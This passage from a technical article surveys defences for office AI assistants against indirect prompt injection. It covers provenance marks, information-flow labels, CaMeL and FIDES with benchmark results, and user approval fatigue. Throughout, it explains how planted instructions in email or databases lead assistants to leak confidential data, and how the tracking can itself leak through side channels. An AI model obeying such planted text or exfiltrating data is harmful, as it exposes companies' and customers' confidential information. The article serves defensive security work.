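A simpler option for the manufacturer is to control who can add to the collection. It could let only the product team publish repair documents and require a second person to approve each one. Permission to write should be separate from permission to read, since employees who consult the manuals usually have no reason to change them. The system should also record who supplied each document and when, so that if a supplier's account is compromised, the company can find and remove everything that came from it.

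Email can't have an approval step like this, so it needs provenance marking, which means storing each chunk with a record of its source. Trusted software should set this mark based on how the document arrived, because an attacker can write anything in the text. If an employee saves a customer's attachment to a team site, the file should keep its "outside" mark. Copying and pasting the text can lose the mark, and so can saving the assistant's summary as a new document. The mark also doesn't show that a document is true or harmless.

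### Excluding outside text, marking it and training the model

The surest way to stop planted instructions is to keep outside text out of any context that contains private data. The manufacturer could offer a search tool for internal documents that excludes outside email, and a separate assistant for customer messages that can't open internal files. The sales employee would then find it harder to get help with a reply that needs both the customer's complaint and the internal price list. Planted text could also still get in if an employee saved it as an internal document without its mark.

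Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. They also suggest a milder measure, in which the application puts markers around outside text and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything between them. The application must first remove any matching markers from that text, or an attacker could fake the end of the marked section.

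Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that spotlighting, their version of marking, reduced successful attacks from more than 50% to less than 2% in early tests. But the markers are only more text in the context, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in data. They show it a user's request along with a document that contains an unrelated command, then reward answers that fulfil the request and ignore the command. With enough varied examples, the model should learn to do the same with documents it hasn't seen.

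Neither marking nor training has held up well against an adaptive attacker. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, including spotlighting and specially trained models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero.

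Newer models resist better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser succeeded about 1% of the time, even though the attacking program adapted its attempts, and said this was still a meaningful risk. For an attacker who can send email to a whole company, 1% may be enough. If the assistants of 200 employees each retrieved the email once, and each had an independent 1% chance of obeying it, the chance of at least one success would be

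$$1-0.99^{200}\approx0.87.$$

Better training can't fully solve the problem either, because employees sometimes want the assistant to act on what an email says. If a customer asks for the latest price list and the sales employee tells the assistant to "deal with this", the assistant has to follow the customer's request. If the email also asks for the customer's discount history, the assistant would need to know what the employee intended to decide whether to follow that request too. Marking and training are worth using because they stop many attacks with little effort, but they shouldn't be the only protection for confidential data.

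### Removing links and restricting outgoing connections

A company can also assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and block the routes by which data could leave. Copilot's link filter caught one known dangerous link format but missed others. Allowing only a few known formats and showing everything else as plain text is safer.

The assistant can cite its sources without the model writing web addresses. The model could write "document 3", for example, and ordinary code could replace this with the address the application already has for that document. An attacker might get the model to cite the wrong document but couldn't add a discount to the address. The application should clean generated files in the same way before saving them where another program might process them.

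Data can still leak when the answer contains no links, so the company also has to restrict what its systems may connect to. The Copilot page in EchoLeak allowed images from about 30 domains or groups of domains. One entry covered every site under sharepoint.com, where any Microsoft customer can create a site. Bing was already on the list in 2025, before SearchLeak and ReLeak used it. Varonis advises companies to look for trusted domains with services that fetch an address supplied by the user, because these services can pass data to an outsider. Blocking all web images is the simplest solution for an assistant that doesn't need them.

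A sandbox for code should have no network connection unless a task requires one. The company should test this itself, since ReLeak showed that even a written guarantee can be wrong. It can run a harmless program in the sandbox that tries to contact a server the company controls, and repeat the test after every major update.

Assistants that browse the web need a different rule, because fetching pages is their job. The tool could open only addresses that the user typed or that came directly from a trusted search service, and refuse any that the model wrote itself. This prevents the model from putting a confidential text into an address, but the choice of page can still carry a little information. Suppose an attacker can read the visitor logs of an approved site with 1,024 pages. Each visit then reveals up to

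$$\log_2 1{,}024=10\ \text{bits}.$$

A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so four visits would be enough to send it. A 10,000-character document, at 8 bits per character, would take 8,000 visits, which a limit on page requests would easily stop.

Leaks through email are harder to prevent, because an email has to contain text and go to someone outside the company. The manufacturer can require the sales employee to choose the recipient and approve the final text before the assistant sends the email. This works well for a short reply to one customer, but an employee who approves dozens of messages a day may stop reading them. Software outside the model could instead check whether the recipient is allowed to receive the data used to write each message, if that data carries labels that the model can't change.

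## Enforcing rules on data flow outside the model

Most office assistants combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he advises users to avoid this combination because catching 95% of attacks is still a "failing grade" in web security. The manufacturer could use separate assistants for internal files and customer email, or let one assistant read everything but stop it from sending anything out. With the second option, employees would have to copy the assistant's answers into messages by hand.

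According to Willison, companies that sell assistants have usually fixed leaks by blocking the route through which data escaped. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a paper by 11 authors whose designs also sacrifice some capability, deliberately preventing an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

A less drastic option is to restrict the assistant only when all three are present. It could send email freely until it reads something from an outsider, and then lose that ability for the rest of the task. This requires software that tracks what the assistant has read.

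### How labels combine

Information-flow control labels every item with who may read it and how trustworthy it is, and enforces those labels on everything derived from it. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976. When an item is derived from several sources, only people who may read every source may read it, as with an adapter trained on several documents. The item is trusted only if every source is trusted.

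Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy may read the manufacturer's cost sheet, but only Ana and Ben may read its discount list. An answer that draws on both has the readers

$$\{\text{Ana, Ben, Cy}\}\cap\{\text{Ana, Ben}\}=\{\text{Ana, Ben}\}.$$

Cy isn't allowed to receive the answer, even if the model took only one harmless phrase from the discount list. Software can't reliably determine which parts of the context influenced an answer, so it has to treat every part as an influence.

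Now Ana asks the assistant to deal with an email that Petra Lang, a customer's engineer, sent to Ana and Ben. Only Ana, Ben and Lang may read the email, and it is untrusted because Lang is an outsider. If the assistant has all three items in its context, whatever it writes next is untrusted, and only Ana and Ben may read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules that a program outside the model can check. The reader rule allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read all the data that influenced it. The trust rule allows a consequential action, such as sending a message or making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it.

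| Next action | Reader rule | Trust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Show the answer to Ana | Allows it | Doesn't apply |
| Send the answer to Ben | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Send the answer to Cy | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Send the answer to Lang | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Change Lang's discount | Doesn't apply | Blocks it |

Enforcing both rules is safest, but then Ana can't even have the assistant send Ben a note. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of a looser policy, which allows a message if the context is trusted or if all recipients may already read the content, and otherwise requires the user's approval. The note to Ben would go out, and the messages to Cy and Lang would need Ana's approval. Without Lang's email, this policy would let the assistant send the discount list to Cy, on the assumption that only Ana could have requested it. That assumption is wrong if the model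 misinterprets her request.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

Labels alone would block much of an assistant's work, because a single outside email makes its whole context untrusted. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between a model that plans and acts but never sees untrusted text and a second model that reads the untrusted text but can't take any action.

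CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, builds on this idea. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send the price list to the customer who requested it in her latest email.

1. The planning model sees only Ana's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email   = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("Who wants the price list?", email)
prices  = open_document("price list")
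send_email(to=address, attachment=prices)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the text with its source and permitted readers.
3. The reading model finds the address in the email. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from the email, and the planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. If the address isn't a known, trusted one, it can ask Ana.

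An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can get the reading model to return the attacker's address. The original two-model design had no defence against that, so CaMeL adds the check in step 4. Another benefit, Willison points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), is that the company hosting the planning model never receives the email or the price list, and a smaller reading model could run on the user's own computer.

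### FIDES hides text until the planner needs it

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one action at a time:

1. The planning model proposes an action, and a policy engine checks its labels before the software carries it out.
2. If the result has a stricter label than the current context, the software stores it in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
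3. The planning model can pass the variable to another action unseen, or have an isolated second model answer a question about it. That answer goes into a new variable.
4. If the planning model has to see a variable to decide what to do next, it can open it, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

This suits tasks that depend on what a document says, such as checking whether Lang wants a meeting and, if so, adding it to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which carries one bit. A choice among eight actions carries three bits, while free text can hold a complete set of instructions. A company might therefore let the planner act on an untrusted "yes". Lang's email could still cause an unwanted calendar entry, but it couldn't make the assistant do something outside the plan.

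### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, along with planted instructions meant to divert the assistant. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| | No protection | Labels and checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
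| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers decided the benchmark had scored wrongly. The checks alone stopped every attack, while FIDES without the checks let 21 through. Hiding text mainly helps complete tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Even so, average completion across the four settings fell from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. The researchers also report a loss of only 6.3%, but they measured this with a stronger model, o1, and with the checks switched off.

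Some of the lost tasks conflict with the trust rule itself. Many banking tasks have the assistant read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule forbids when the file is untrusted.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Other tests found much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured a completion rate of about 30%, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL's programs often fetched the right information and then stopped before the final step, so some of its security in those runs came from leaving tasks unfinished.

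Differences in setup may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it receives any results, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these descriptions to get reasonable performance.

They also tested newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In these tests, CaMeL enforced the plan but had no rules about who may receive data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking setting.

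On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All 949 attacks failed against GPT-5.5 even without any protection, so AgentDojo's fixed attacks are too easy to resist to show how much CaMeL adds to such a model's security. An adaptive attacker might do better.

The amount of extra computation depends on the design. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected GPT-4o on the median task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reported an overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES overhead was higher because FIDES sends the planner the full history at every step.

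### Leaks between agents and inside the tracking

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applications. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the coworker.

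The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it. On the maintenance tasks, it lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In the first, a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and CaMeL doesn't track the retries. About 34 such bits would reveal a ten-digit phone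 number.

They therefore built a small programming language whose tracking rules come with computer-checked proofs. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL running without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) instead adds formal checks of the plan before it runs.

The best results also depend on clearly defined tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through the command line and found no measurable drop in successful attacks. Its conclusions cover only that adaptation.

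Companies can already try some of this. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line programming assistant also has experimental support, but only for selected tools. In both cases, developers have to switch the protection on.

### Labels that only get stricter

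Combining labels can only remove readers, so an assistant that reads widely soon produces text that few people may receive. Suppose the manufacturer has 500 employees and ten documents, each of which a different random 80% of them may read. The number who may read an answer drawn from all ten is about

$$500\times0.8^{10}\approx54.$$

A context also quickly loses its trusted status as chunks are added. If each chunk independently has a 10% chance of coming from an untrusted outside source, the probability that ten chunks include at least one untrusted chunk is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Microsoft warns that in its version of FIDES, once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the item.

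In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated the spread of this "label creep" among agents without using a language model. In tasks of 20 actions, four of which introduced sensitive data, routing everything through one central agent made about 5 percentage points more of the actions sensitive than direct links did. Giving the sensitive actions to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread. Using more agents did too, but 20 agents with direct links have 190 connections to monitor, compared with ten for five agents. No arrangement prevented the spread completely, so someone sometimes has to remove a label.

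*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Declassification lets specified secret information out, and endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The company has to decide who may do each. Ana may read the discount list, but she may not necessarily show it to a customer. The list's owner should decide that. Ana could reasonably endorse a delivery date in Lang's email.

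The model shouldn't make either decision, because the text it reads could influence it. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document after an injection classifier checks it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. EchoLeak got past such a classifier.

A permission granted by mistake does less damage if it is narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026) allows a release only once and ties it to the exact text, recipient and source versions. If the owner of the discount list approved one line for Lang, the assistant couldn't reuse that approval to send her the whole list. The software can't control what Lang does with the line afterwards.

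### Wrong labels

Oversharing defeats the reader rule just as it defeats a permission filter, and trust labels can also be wrong. If a developer forgets to label a tool's data, Microsoft's toolkit treats that data as trusted and public, which can disable both rules for it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, but it would block more work until developers had labelled everything.

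Broad labels cause subtler errors. GitHub's software marks files and issues from private repositories as trusted. If an employee copies an outsider's bug report into a private repository, the software marks that text as trusted too.

AgentDojo's results don't measure this risk. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be.

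### Why approval requests lose their effect

When a rule blocks a useful action, the software can ask the user to approve it. This protects data only if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

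Stronger evidence comes from a coding experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic classifier. The decline within sessions is still a good reason to ask for approval rarely.

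The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but let 116 through. It can take over routine approvals, though without the guarantee that a fixed rule gives.

Users paid more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The manufacturer could therefore show Ana one plan for the whole task and ask her again only if a message would reveal something to a new recipient. Microsoft recommends that the request include the recipient's name and the data to be shared, which gives her something specific to check.

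### False answers and permitted leaks

These systems limit what an assistant may do but don't make its answers true. In FIDES, an email can make the isolated model return an empty summary, and the assistant will pass that summary on. If a supplier's email gives a false tightening torque, the assistant can repeat it without breaking either rule. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only changed text as successful, so their count of zero successful attacks doesn't cover this kind of harm.

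False information can also change the outcome of a fixed plan. If CaMeL's program pays an invoice when the reading model reports that the goods have arrived, a false delivery notice can trigger the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found the same weakness in agents that work from screenshots, where a fake cookie banner could make an agent click in the wrong place.

An unintentional error can have a similar effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a different period when they couldn't find data for the one requested. The program had been written in advance and sometimes continued as if the data were for the requested period.

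Some leaks also remain possible. FIDES tracks data that moves directly, but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's choice of actions. If the assistant contacts a supplier only when a secret budget exceeds a certain amount, the supplier learns something about the budget from being contacted, even if the message's text is harmless. And labels don't stop the sales employee from working out the northern closure from three documents that all staff may read.
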